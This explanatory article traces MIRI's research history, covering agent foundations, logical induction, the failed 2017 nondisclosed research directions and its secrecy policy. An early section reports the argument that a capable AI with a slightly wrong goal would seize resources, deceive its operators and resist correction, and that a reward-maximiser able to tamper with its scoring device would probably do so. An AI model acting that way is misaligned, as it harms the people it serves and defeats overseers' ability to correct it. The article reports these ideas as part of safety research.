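# MIRI's research setbacks, 2017 to 2022, and the "Death With Dignity" post

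## What was MIRI, and what did it mean to put theory first?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It researches alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. MIRI describes itself as the first organisation to work on this as a technical problem, and for years it relied mainly on mathematics rather than on experiments with existing AI. It stopped publishing most of its results in 2018 and said in 2020 that its main research push had largely failed. On 1 April 2022 its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote that humanity would not solve alignment and should aim to "die with dignity".

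### From speeding up AI to aligning it

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the founders wanted smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption once he looked into what a safe AI would require. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalls looking back in late 2002 at his 1997 AI proposals and realising what they would have done. By about 2003 the institute had turned to alignment, which it then called "Friendly AI".

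According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Yudkowsky was the entire organisation until 2004, and by 2006 most of its effort went into outreach. MIRI ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and helped build the rationality community, a loose network of readers interested in clear reasoning and in threats to humanity's survival.

In early 2013 it gave up most of this work. A separate organisation took over the rationality training, Singularity University acquired the Summit, and the institute took its present name and made mathematical research its main business. MIRI (2013) explained that groups at Oxford and Cambridge had started doing outreach with a prestige that MIRI could not match, and that mathematicians can work on a clearly stated problem without sharing any of MIRI's opinions about AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had commented on one draft within hours of its appearance.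 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, gave another reason in a discussion with Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation (*10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*). He said somebody had to start making technical progress, and he thought nobody else would.

MIRI was tiny. Five workshops in 2013 drew 35 researchers, but at the end of that year MIRI had five full-time staff, and only one of them, Yudkowsky, did research. In the summer of 2015 the research team had three people.

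### Why a capable AI might not do what its makers want

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out the research agenda behind this work. It starts from the premise that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. Even without malice or a desire for power, a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have a reason to take resources that people are using. It would also have a reason to deceive its operators and resist correction, because if they rewrote it, it would no longer pursue its old goal.

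With ordinary software, programmers find the mistake, shut the program down and fix it. Soares and Fallenstein doubted that this would work on something smarter than the programmers. They also doubted that testing would catch the mistake beforehand, and cited a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell. The two researchers used a genetic algorithm, a search that breeds and selects variations, to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a radio receiver and amplified the signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed this possibility.

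Evolution is a second example. Natural selection "trained" humans to pass on their genes, but humans want things that are merely correlated with passing on genes, and they invented birth control. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, makes repeated small changes that reduce a measured error. In a 2018 strategy update, Nate Soares, who became MIRI's leading voice on research strategy, worried that it could similarly produce a system that scores well while aiming at something else.

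### Unlimited computing power, and still no answer

Theory-first research seeks a conceptual or mathematical understanding of alignment before testing methods on current AI systems. Soares made the fullest case for it in *MIRI's Approach* (July 2015). He agreed that extensive testing was essential, but thought it insufficient without an understanding of why a system works. To find gaps in that understanding, he asked what researchers would still be unable to solve if the problem were far easier.

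Soares argued that nobody would know how to program a computer the size of Jupiter to fill the universe with diamond, even with ample computing power and no complicated human value to specify.

This is less obvious than it sounds, because a brute-force recipe exists for many AI tasks. The computer treats every possible program, up to some length, as a hypothesis about the world. It discards the ones that contradict its observations, weights the rest by simplicity, and picks the actions that they predict will bring the highest score. The recipe works if the score comes from a device that the machine cannot tamper with. (If it can, tampering is probably the best-scoring plan.) But no device measures the amount of diamond in the universe, so the machine would have to count carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms in its own model of the world. That is difficult because the hypotheses are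 opaque programs, with no labels to show which parts represent atoms. The machine would also have to keep the same goal after discovering that atoms consist of smaller particles.

Soares's favourite precedent was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because no move necessarily follows from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching the tree of all legal continuations. No real computer can finish that search, and it took another 46 years to build a program, Deep Blue, that could beat the world champion. Deep Blue searched only part of the tree, but its designers needed the idea of the tree. Soares and Fallenstein admit that in many fields practice came before theory, but they claim that the order matters when a mistake could kill people.

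In the comments on the 2015 post, Jacob Cannell objected that modern machine learning resembles computer graphics, a field of useful approximations where people prove little and find out what works by trying it. He argued that assuming unlimited computing power might therefore direct attention to the wrong problems. Soares answered that builders of 1970s expert systems, programs made of hand-written rules, could have said the same until Judea Pearl and others worked out a proper theory of probabilistic reasoning for machines. Cannell replied that Pearl's methods displaced expert systems in only a few areas, and that neural networks finally replaced them. Cannell turned out to be right about how capable AI would arrive, but that leaves open whether trial and error is also enough to make it safe, which was Soares's concern.

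MIRI called the resulting programme agent foundations. It studies how a reasoner that is part of its own world can reason, decide and trust its successors. One problem involves the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. When an agent plays against an exact copy of itself, standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends betrayal, although the copy will make the same move as the agent. Another problem arises when an agent that accepts only formal proofs wants to build a smarter successor. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the agent cannot prove its own proof system consistent, so it cannot justify trusting a successor that uses the same system.

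### Rockets and deconfusion

None of this looks much like AI safety, and Yudkowsky wrote a dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, to explain why it might be. The dialogue, on MIRI's website, is set in a world that has aeroplanes but neither Newtonian mechanics nor calculus. Beth, of the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, fears that a rocket pointed at the Moon will not get there. Alfonso suggests steering fins. Beth's colleagues are studying how to fire an imaginary cannonball so that it circles an airless Earth forever, and Alfonso objects that nobody plans to travel by cannon. Beth agrees, but argues that anyone who could really plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. She thinks the present chance of success is roughly zero, and does not expect her mathematics to turn a 99% chance into certainty.

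The dialogue illustrates MIRI's view but isn't evidence for it. Readers already know that reaching the Moon required Newton's mechanics, but whether AI is missing a comparable theory is disputed. *An extended rocket alignment analogy*, a later post written at the AI safety company Conjecture, adds that mechanics helped, but a Moon landing also required solving many other hard problems.

Beth is after what MIRI calls deconfusion, which means making a topic clear enough to think about without talking nonsense. Soares uses infinity as his example. How can 8 plus infinity still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides? The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about this, but a student today who is no cleverer than they were doesn't have to be, because later mathematicians worked out coherent concepts that anyone can learn. Progress in deconfusion is hard to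 see from outside, and Soares conceded that people would have to judge MIRI's newer work mostly by abstract argument, with few demonstrations.

### Logical induction

The best example of what MIRI meant by success appeared in September 2016. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) opens with the question of what the 10^100th digit of pi is. A sensible person who cannot compute the answer gives each possible digit a probability of about 10%, but standard probability theory does not allow this.

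*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the 87,653rd digit of pi to explain the difficulty. Let φ be the claim that this digit is a 7. One law of probability says that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). If φ is true, it is a mathematical truth and everything implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. So P(φ) must be at least P(1 + 1 = 2), which is 1. If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation makes P(φ) equal to 0. The theory in effect assumes a reasoner that has already worked out every consequence of what it knows. That assumption is harmless for coins and dice, but it doesn't help a machine that has to estimate what a long computation, perhaps its own code, will do.

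MIRI already had two partial solutions. One method kept probabilities consistent with known logical relations, so that two claims known to exclude each other got probabilities adding up to at most 1. Another learned frequencies, such as each digit appearing about 10% of the time in pi. To the researchers' surprise, simple versions of the two methods seemed incompatible, and Scott Garrabrant found logical induction while looking for a method that did both.

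His idea treats probabilities as prices. Every mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and a probability of 50% means the reasoner will buy or sell the share at 50 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps proving theorems. The logical induction criterion says, roughly, that no trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. It covers every strategy computable in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for efficiency.

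If the price of "the nth digit of pi is a 7" stayed at 50 cents for every n, a trader could sell one share of each for 50 cents and pay out $1 about one time in ten. The trader would gain an average of 40 cents a share, forever. The criterion rules this out, so prices must settle near 10 cents unless there is an efficient way to predict the digits. Similarly, if "this program outputs 3" and "this program outputs 4" each cost 80 cents, a trader could sell both for $1.60 and pay out at most $1. Over a long run of such programs, the two prices must come to total no more than about $1, often well before anyone could finish running the programs. The same criterion therefore makes prices reflect both frequencies and logical relations, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm satisfies it.

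The algorithm can also handle statements about itself. For the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 50% today", its probability settles extremely close to 50%, and no efficient method can predict whether it will be above or below. The algorithm also learns to give more weight to its future beliefs than to its present ones, which bears on the problem of trusting a successor.

Garrabrant and colleagues call logical induction "ultimately impractical": it wastes computing power, it has no means of prioritizing questions, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2016), compares it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, an ideal method of learning from observations that no computer can carry out. Logical induction covered unproved mathematics, which Solomonoff's theory did not. By the standard of deconfusion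 this was progress, because it gave a precise account of something people had previously described only vaguely.

In *2018 research plans and predictions*, MIRI rated its own work in this area 5 out of 5 for both 2015 and 2016. Outside MIRI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the paper "major" in *Stuff That's Happened* and wrote that it addressed a question readers of his blog kept raising. By 2018, Soares was fairly modest about the result, describing logical inductors as giving "at least a clue" about why people say "probably" in mathematics. The result was a real theorem about reasoning, but its connection to making any actual AI safe was still only a hope.

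### The other way of working

Prosaic alignment is work on aligning systems built with today's machine-learning methods, mostly by experiment. The two approaches clashed in 2016, when Open Philanthropy asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess recent MIRI papers before deciding on a grant. One reviewer contrasted the papers with an example of good research from elsewhere. Q-learning, a popular way of training a system by reward, consistently overrates how promising situations are. Other researchers had devised a variant, double Q-learning, that corrects this and measurably improved the performance of modern systems.

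Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that this was worth doing but expected the machine-learning field to do it without MIRI's help. He didn't think that advanced AI would run on formal logic; MIRI used logic because it was the best tool available for describing what programs do. He and the reviewers both expected that, by default, people would build the first smarter-than-human systems without understanding how they reason. Soares thought this was more dangerous than the reviewers did, and he was more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. He needed to be right about both, because even a badly needed theory does little good if it arrives too late to influence how anyone builds AI.

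Few people on either side were purists. MIRI had a research agenda on machine-learning systems as well as one on agent foundations. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers, who doubted that MIRI's problems about self-reference would affect practical AI, cited Paul Christiano. Christiano had himself been a MIRI research associate and had contributed one of the main ideas at its 2013 workshops. In 2017, MIRI's own theorists began writing software.

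## What did MIRI begin in 2017, and how did it fail?

In early 2017 MIRI moved much of its effort into projects that combined theory with writing software, which it called its new research directions. It kept nearly all of their technical content private under its policy of not publishing by default. The public knows about the projects from strategy updates, fundraising posts and staff comments, which cover MIRI's hopes fairly well but contain very little about what anybody built.

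### Why theorists started writing code

In December 2017, MIRI told donors that it wanted to try some ideas out "in implementation" (MIRI 2017). It had hired its first engineers for this, including Jesse Liptrap, a mathematician who had spent four years at Google, and Nick Tarleton, formerly lead architect at a search start-up. It warned in a footnote that most experiments fail. Benya Fallenstein, who wrote the 2014 research agenda with Soares, had begun a predecessor to this work around 2015, and the new directions grew out of ideas that she, Yudkowsky and Soares each had.

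MIRI reached the plan by reasoning backwards from a future in which somebody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at or above human level, and it has gone well. MIRI's best guess was that the developers in that future had understood their system all along. They knew which problem each part was solving and how the parts interacted, much as the designers of secure software can explain why it has no unforeseen hole. They also refused any modification that would have spoiled this understanding.

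MIRI doubted that most routes to AGI would produce systems people understood well enough to align, or that anyone could make an opaque system alignable afterwards without years of delay. It therefore thought somebody had to find an understandable approach early enough for AGI developers to adopt it. Nate Soares wrote in the November 2018 update that even if current systems became much more robust, an AGI built on similar principles would still be too opaque to align.

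### What MIRI was looking for

The most ambitious project was an alternative to gradient descent. If θ is the list of numbers that makes up a neural network and L(θ) is its measured error, each step of gradient descent replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the error rises fastest and η is a small step size. The rule is very general because it works for any error with a slope. But it doesn't refer to how the network arrives at its answers, so the programmers get numbers that work without an explanation of why.

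Soares wanted something as broadly applicable as gradient descent, but designed from the start so that people could understand and direct the result. He was not trying to beat machine learning on speed or convenience, and said MIRI's algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures soon. He admitted that there were many foolish ways to attempt this, but thought MIRI's way had a chance.

Some readers couldn't see what such an alternative would look like. In the discussion under *On MIRI's new research directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that anything able to recognise cats will be complicated, whatever kind of model you choose. Perhaps you could force the model to build itself from small reusable units, each about the size of a human thought, with few connections between them, but the commenter doubted that people would understand the trained result even then. Resnets,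 a successful kind of neural network, work well because their designers stopped pretending that each unit does one job that is meaningful to humans. The objection seems serious, and it concerns the part of the work that MIRI kept private, so outsiders couldn't tell whether Soares had an answer.

Another commenter thought MIRI was confused by its own use of the word "optimisation". In machine learning, the word usually means finding the highest or lowest point of a function. MIRI also used it for an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences, which is a different operation and often requires different algorithms. Soares had already partly conceded the point, writing that if pressed to define optimisation, he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense. MIRI was therefore looking for new foundations for something it could not yet define properly, though Soares saw that as a reason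 to do the work.

He also hoped to find parts of cognition that someone inspecting the program could follow as thinking. Early AI programs, nicknamed "good old-fashioned AI", were fairly readable because they consisted of symbols and hand-written rules. Neural networks can do things that nobody knows how to write rules for, but are much harder to read. Soares didn't want to go back to hand-written rules or entirely give up processing below the level of symbols. He gave no example of what would lie in between, but one possibility is a planning program that keeps its goal, its options and its reasons for rejecting each option as separate objects that a person can look up.

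The remaining theme was experiments on alignment problems "deeper" than any researchers had previously put into a computer environment. Soares did not name the problems, but a puzzle elsewhere in his post suggests what he might have meant by depth. Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, reason only about a board. Even with enormous computing power, they would not try to take over the world, because their calculations don't include it. Some alignment difficulties start only when a system reasons about the real world, and Soares could not say precisely what that involves. It can't require an accurate picture of physics, since hunter-gatherers who believed in forest spirits could still reason about the real world.

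He also told applicants that the work might help show whether there is a watertight way to limit how much optimisation happens inside a system. Such a limit would be valuable because a system that searches harder than its builders realise may find plans they never considered. MIRI has not said whether anyone ran an experiment on this.

### Haskell and type theory

All the projects used abstract theory to reason about the programs MIRI was building. Soares wrote that in practice this meant writing much of the code in Haskell and often thinking about it in terms of type theory.

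Haskell is a functional programming language, in which programmers mostly build programs by combining functions instead of listing instructions for the machine to carry out in order. Each function has a type, which describes the kinds of input it takes and output it returns. The compiler, which translates the code into a form the machine can run, rejects the program if the types do not fit together. Types also normally show whether a function can do anything besides compute an answer, such as write to a file, so a reader can learn a good deal about a function before running it.

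MIRI (2019) also asked for experience with dependent types, which are more powerful because they can refer to particular values. For example, a programmer can declare that joining a list of m items to a list of n items produces a list of m + n items, and code that loses an item will not compile. With rich enough types, writing a program of a given type amounts to proving a theorem, and the compiler checks the proof.

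This attracted people who wanted guarantees about a system before switching it on. But types help only with properties that somebody can state precisely. Nobody knows how to write "pursues the goals its makers intend" as a type, so that part of the problem still needed the theory.

Edward Kmett, the best-known Haskell programmer at MIRI, was not really part of the secret project. MIRI (2018) announced that he had joined and, in the same announcement, appealed to other functional programmers, whose skills it thought particularly suitable. But Kmett was designing a new language for writing highly complex programs with known desirable properties, and MIRI said this research was independent of its new directions and outside its core focus.

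### Why engineers could now help

Until then, Soares wrote, the only way MIRI knew to speed up its research was to find an unusual kind of mathematician who closely shared its taste in problems. He thought the new directions relaxed this constraint, because researchers could build software to test their intuitions and engineers could build the infrastructure to run such tests quickly. He wanted people as capable as a very good Google programmer, but did not require a PhD, research experience or a background in machine learning.

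Engineers would also get clearer feedback than people working on agent foundations, because they could see whether their code type-checked or whether they had a proof. Soares wrote that the work seemed to "give out its own guideposts", so newcomers needed less of a feel for which questions mattered. This was probably true of the daily work, but a successful type-check only shows that a program is consistent with its specification, and code can pass without bringing an aligned AGI any closer.

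MIRI was also in a hurry, because many of its staff were alarmed by how fast machine learning was advancing. Donations had grown enough to pay for more people. If engineers' work led to research progress, Soares thought it "very possible" that MIRI could clear up enough confusion in time to pass its understanding on to the builders of AGI.

"None of us expect this research to die soon," he wrote, and some at MIRI hoped that it would eventually offer a way to approach every basic alignment problem, at least for AI systems with limited tasks. This was much more optimistic than the footnote about failed experiments a year earlier.

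Soares did mention one concrete result. While focusing on the new directions, he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of "tiling agents", MIRI's name for the problem of trusting a successor. He said the paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually". MIRI (2018) also called the paper forthcoming in its fundraising post. But tiling agents was an old problem from agent foundations, so even this result was a by-product of the new research and not an alternative to gradient descent.

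### December 2019: steady progress, few results

Two years after the first engineers joined, the research team had grown to nearly 20 people. In the 2019 fundraising post Soares reported "steady progress", though slower than he had expected. He felt a little less confused each week. He and his colleagues would get stuck on a difficulty for hours, then realise they had been thinking about it the wrong way.

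His example was the discovery that three apparently unrelated problems all needed order theory, or something like it. Order theory is the mathematics of rankings, including those that leave some pairs unranked. (In a family tree, a grandmother ranks above her grandchildren, but two cousins have no ranking relative to each other.) When one tool fits several problems, pieces of different frameworks turn out to be the same, and the whole becomes simpler.

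Soares had nevertheless expected more exciting results by then. He was disappointed by how much of the time had been spent resolving his own confusion and strengthening his frameworks. He hoped this groundwork would lead to progress on the main obstacles in alignment, and expected to see such results "reasonably soon". MIRI added that years can pass between sizeable results in this kind of research. It still considered the work very worthwhile and planned to keep hiring.

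Soares was candid to tell donors this during a fundraiser, but his evidence of progress was mainly a feeling of increasing clarity. Researchers may feel that way when they are about to solve a problem or when they are tidying up a framework that leads nowhere, and outsiders had no results they could use to judge which was happening. The feeling was a poor guide in this case, since Soares had lost hope in the project a year later.

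### December 2020: "largely failed"

MIRI (2020) announced the failure in *2020 Updates and Strategy*, a post by its chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon. In it, Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. The project was an attempt to develop practical foundations for alignable AI without relying on gradient-descent-style machine learning.

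Soares was making a judgement about where two people should spend their time. He did not report a proof that the approach could not work, or an experiment with bad results. He was describing the part of the hidden research he had cared about most, and his description fits the search for a new kind of optimisation better than the other two themes. Bourgon said more broadly that senior staff had become more pessimistic about the 2017 approach as a whole. In its newsletter, MIRI said more mildly that it had made less concrete progress than expected and was scaling the work back.

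Soares said he was uncertain whether the project failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the domain was difficult in itself, or because the underlying theory was flawed. The cause matters to anyone considering another attempt. A better team could correct bad execution, and more people or more years might be enough for a hard domain, but neither would help if the theory was wrong.

Soares did not say which he thought most likely. He and many of his colleagues still had some hope in the theory, and thought that someone might rescue the projects by correcting mistakes in how MIRI had gone about them. That suggests they had not concluded that the theory was at fault. But people usually find it hard to give up a theory after working on it for years, so their hope isn't strong evidence that the theory was right.

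Soares also said that part of the reason for losing hope was that the work was moving too slowly, given how soon he thought AGI might arrive and how hard he thought alignment was. If a project needed thirty years to succeed and AGI were fifteen years away, a team would be right to drop it and look for something faster, even if the theory were correct and everyone were doing their job well. The deadline therefore helps explain why MIRI stopped, but not why the work was slow. Bad execution, a hard domain and a flawed theory could each have slowed it down.

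The pandemic may have led MIRI to turn away from its 2017 research directions sooner than it otherwise would have. In March 2020 MIRI largely moved out of Berkeley to more rural areas, where many of its researchers lived and worked together in small groups. MIRI reported that this shortened their feedback cycles and led them to put more effort into experiments on the questions that mattered most to their plans, and that they changed direction more often as a result. It called the turn away from the 2017 directions the biggest such change.

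MIRI had nothing ready to replace the project. Bourgon said it might house a variety of approaches, commit to an entirely new one, or carry parts of the 2017 theory over into later plans. Its leaders remained as pessimistic as before about most other alignment proposals, and said that whatever they tried next was unlikely to resemble the work popular elsewhere.

### What happened to the staff and the work

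Some of the staff who had worked on these projects left MIRI because its new direction moved away from the work that suited them best. Others stayed and tried to rescue the 2017 research, and a third group moved on to different experiments. MIRI did not say who was in each group or how many people each included.

In January 2024, MIRI described the hidden research as an "engineering-heavy" set of directions and reported that it had continued to support them on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. It reported no breakthrough from the rescue attempts.

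Accounts by individual staff add little, and neither Buck Shlegeris nor Kmett described a particular program or result. In *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* (2019), a question-and-answer session, Shlegeris said that his undisclosed research involved thinking about various kinds of mathematics and implementing things. Kmett wrote after about 16 months at MIRI that he worked "around the edges". His own projects needed a lot of outside feedback, which he could not get if he worked in secret, but he sometimes helped when one of the private projects came close to his expertise. He later became head of software at the AI chip company Groq, and then founded another hardware company, Positron AI.

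In *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience*, Kwa (2023) recalled working in a small team that Soares loosely mentored. That team began in September 2022, so Kwa's experience can't establish what went wrong between 2017 and 2020.

A MIRI employee, answering a potential donor's questions in the comments on *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser*, recalled an ambitious project in which many people worked on a speculative idea. In the employee's personal opinion, it was "absolutely the right bet" but "resulted in (essentially) nothing". The employee dated the project to 2020 and 2021, when MIRI was already scaling back the 2017 directions. The employee may have misremembered the years or meant another project, so the comment is weak evidence about the 2017 work.

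### Agent foundations was not what failed

After the 2020 announcement, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, explained that MIRI was scaling back the new research directions but still pursuing the projects linked to agent foundations. He was correcting readers who took the announcement to mean that MIRI had given up on agent foundations. He used "agent foundations" to mean the 2014 agenda and "embedded agency", a later name for mostly the same problems.

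MIRI's other statements support him. In 2018 Soares described the two programmes as running in parallel, and MIRI kept hiring for agent foundations, though more slowly than for engineering. The agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, though MIRI made no effort to expand it. The employee who thought the big research push had produced essentially nothing also called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk" in the same comment.

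The misreading is understandable. One of the people Bensinger corrected replied that they had used "agent foundations" loosely, to mean any attempt to understand agency from the ground up. In that sense MIRI had turned away from the approach it considered most promising. Soares had called the new work "quite contiguous" with agent foundations, and warned that anyone unexcited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. The two programmes shared an outlook and several leading figures, but dropping the newer one did not refute any theorem in the older one, and the theorists kept publishing.

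In its 2020 update, MIRI named two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work of the year. One was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames. The usual model of an agent assumes that the agent and its environment are separate things that persist over time and exchange signals through a stable channel. A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds is instead like a table. Each row is an option for the agent, from a set A, and each column is a way the environment could be, from a set E. A function from A × E to W gives the resulting world in each cell. The agent can guarantee an outcome if at least one row has that outcome in every column.

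The same situation can produce many such tables, depending on where you draw the boundary between agent and environment. In a football match, you can treat the whole team as the agent, or only the striker, in which case her teammates' choices move into the columns. You can then ask precisely how the striker's table relates to the team's. Garrabrant used this to define what it means for one agent to be part of another. He also used it to study the order of events in time, which causes trouble for decision theory when an agent bases its choices on predictions about its own actions.

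Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism addresses a different weakness in the standard picture. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns probabilities to everything the reasoner might observe, and shifts its belief towards those that predict well. The usual guarantees assume that one of these hypotheses is true. But a reasoner smaller than the world around it cannot hold a complete and accurate model of that world.

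Kosoy and Appel therefore allow hypotheses that describe only part of what happens. One hypothesis might be that it rains every Sunday, with the other days left open. It corresponds to the set M of all probability distributions in which it rains every Sunday. The agent then chooses the policy π that maximises its minimum expected score over all μ in M. It can learn to carry an umbrella on Sundays even if it never learns to predict the weather on other days. MIRI liked the framework because it seemed to apply to many of its old problems, including decision theory, reasoning about oneself, and combining probability with logic.

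## Why did MIRI stop publishing by default, and what did that cost?

MIRI announced in November 2018, in the same update that described its new research directions, that most of its results would stay internal "unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". Nate Soares wrote that MIRI would usually base that decision on a specific safety benefit it expected from the release. He called such research "nondisclosed-by-default".

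MIRI went on publishing some of its theory, but it now held back a result unless somebody had a reason to publish it, which reversed the usual practice among researchers. Soares set no deadline for these decisions and warned that the delays could be very long, though he expected useful findings to reach the people building AI eventually. MIRI wanted to choose later whether to share each finding with everybody, with other closed research groups, or only with groups that took security seriously.

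His main reasons were that alignment ideas might help people build more powerful AI, that researchers think more freely in private, that explaining things takes time, and that half-formed ideas help few readers. He said he was explaining his own thinking, not making an argument that should persuade everyone. Each reason can be partly checked against later events.

### Interval arithmetic or probability theory?

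Soares used two analogies to explain why MIRI might not want to share a success.

The first is interval arithmetic. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so small errors build up in long calculations. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. For example, a computer might store the square root of 2 as the interval from 1.414 to 1.415. Squaring that interval gives a result between 1.999 and 2.003, which is certain to contain the true answer, 2. The rules take careful thought to work out, but they don't make any calculation faster. People use them only to be sure that an error is no bigger than they assumed. Soares thought that if MIRI's theory turned out like this, MIRI should spread it as widely as possible, because AI developers would gain only reliability from it.

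His other analogy is probability theory. Probability theory alone doesn't let anyone sort pictures of cats, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking about it much. But the researchers who discovered machine learning relied on it heavily, and their successors still use it to think about their algorithms. The seventeenth-century mathematicians who developed it to answer questions about gambling could not have predicted this use.

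MIRI said it couldn't tell in advance which of the two its own work would resemble. Deconfusion produces concepts whose uses depend on what other people combine them with, perhaps five or ten years later. A clear account of how a machine can pursue a goal reliably might also show someone how to build a machine that pursues goals better. Soares therefore favoured withholding work at first, because MIRI could not make it secret again after publishing it.

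The danger of publishing depends on how far off AGI is. If deep learning was already close to it, as Soares admitted it might be, a new theory would come too late to influence how people build powerful AI, so there would be little reason to hide it. But MIRI's staff disagreed about this, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near. That is reasonable, but it fits awkwardly with the rest of his case, since MIRI was in a hurry because AGI might be near. Someone who is uncertain about the timing can consistently favor both hurry and secrecy. But if AGI really was near, MIRI was giving up outside help when it had the least time to spare, and getting almost nothing in return.

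The worry is most convincing for the search for an alternative to gradient descent. Every AI company would probably be interested in a new optimisation method that worked on almost anything, even if it was slow at first. The worry is less convincing for pure theory. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quotes, said MIRI checked "paranoidly" that logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. Two years later, Soares wrote that machine-learning researchers were not using it. This is the only test outsiders can examine, but it is a single case, MIRI had already judged the work safe, and two years is short if ideas take five or ten to become useful.

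### Thinking without an audience

Soares reported that many MIRI researchers, including himself, avoided new ideas. They knew that an insight about alignment might also help capabilities, and checking for this was tiring, so they tended not to have the insight at all. Under the new policy, they could have an idea, tell their colleagues, and wait to assess whether it was dangerous until somebody wanted to publish it.

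MIRI had tried this at closed retreats and in closed rooms, where everyone understood that no one could share anything outside without a long, irritating approval process. Researchers said they thought more freely there and their brainstorming went further.

This evidence came from something MIRI had tried, but it's weak. The researchers were judging their own thinking, they knew what the arrangement was for, and Soares mentioned no comparison with open retreats. MIRI later suggested another explanation. In its 2020 update, it said that small research retreats seemed to produce unusually good conversations, in large part because they were new and short. If that was also true of the closed retreats, MIRI could not get the same benefit by staying closed for years. The hidden research then went more slowly than Soares had hoped and largely failed, though it might have failed in public too.

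Soares also wanted to save researchers the time they spent explaining and defending their work. He compared MIRI to start-ups, whose founders often say that working in secret helps them focus. Academic publishing was a poor fit for MIRI anyway. Soares complained that no AI journal or conference would accept a paper whose message was that its authors used to be confused about something and were now slightly less confused.

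But Soares also wrote that writing *Logical Induction* made the researchers less confused. For them, explaining the idea was part of the research. A shortage of time is a reason to write fewer polished papers, but it doesn't justify secrecy, since MIRI could have posted rough notes with little effort.

Soares answered that rough notes would help hardly anyone. His example was Michael Faraday, who discovered a great deal about electricity and magnetism by intuition and recorded it in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later put it into a few equations. Soares thought most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations, and that MIRI's work at the time was, at best, at the stage of Faraday's notes.

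The history supports publishing by default at least as well as it supports withholding. Soares says that Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday, who had published his research and lacked the mathematics to find them alone. If Faraday had withheld his work until it was in its final form, Maxwell could not have built on it.

Soares had better evidence, because he kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood why MIRI had written them. This made him doubt that they were getting much out of his work. He apologised for MIRI's part in the misunderstanding and admitted that the papers he wrote for academic publication poorly explained what he had been confused about.

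MIRI's ideas also seem unlikely to have been both too vague to help other alignment researchers and dangerous enough to hide. Soares could reply that a vague idea may become dangerous years later, once somebody has developed it. But by then somebody might equally have made it useful for safety.

MIRI had not adopted such a policy earlier because of its drawbacks, which Soares expected to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers. People elsewhere would miss insights that could speed up their own work, and MIRI would miss their feedback. Donors would have more trouble judging whether the research deserved support, and keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships. Soares planned to work hard on recruitment and wasn't very worried about slowing other people down, but he expected MIRI to bear the other drawbacks in full. He thought it could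 now accept them because it no longer saw outreach as its job and money had become less scarce.

### The 2016 review

MIRI was hard to judge even when it published. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review, which Soares had answered in his comments, is the best record of how outsiders saw MIRI before the new policy.

MIRI picked five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy wanted to know what additional researchers would contribute, so it asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff. Four of the five were about assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that are impractical to check. The fifth was about a computer system that reasons about computations like its own.

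Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers. Two of them reviewed each of the four results that MIRI had written down. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research and how it would make advanced AI safer. The advisers and staff then met for a day to compare impressions. Dewey later published his own critique of MIRI's approach.

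The remaining result was logical induction. While Open Philanthropy was commissioning the outside reviews, MIRI had not written it up and was asking for it to be kept confidential, so none of the eight academics assessed it. Dewey and Christiano reviewed it based on a presentation they heard.

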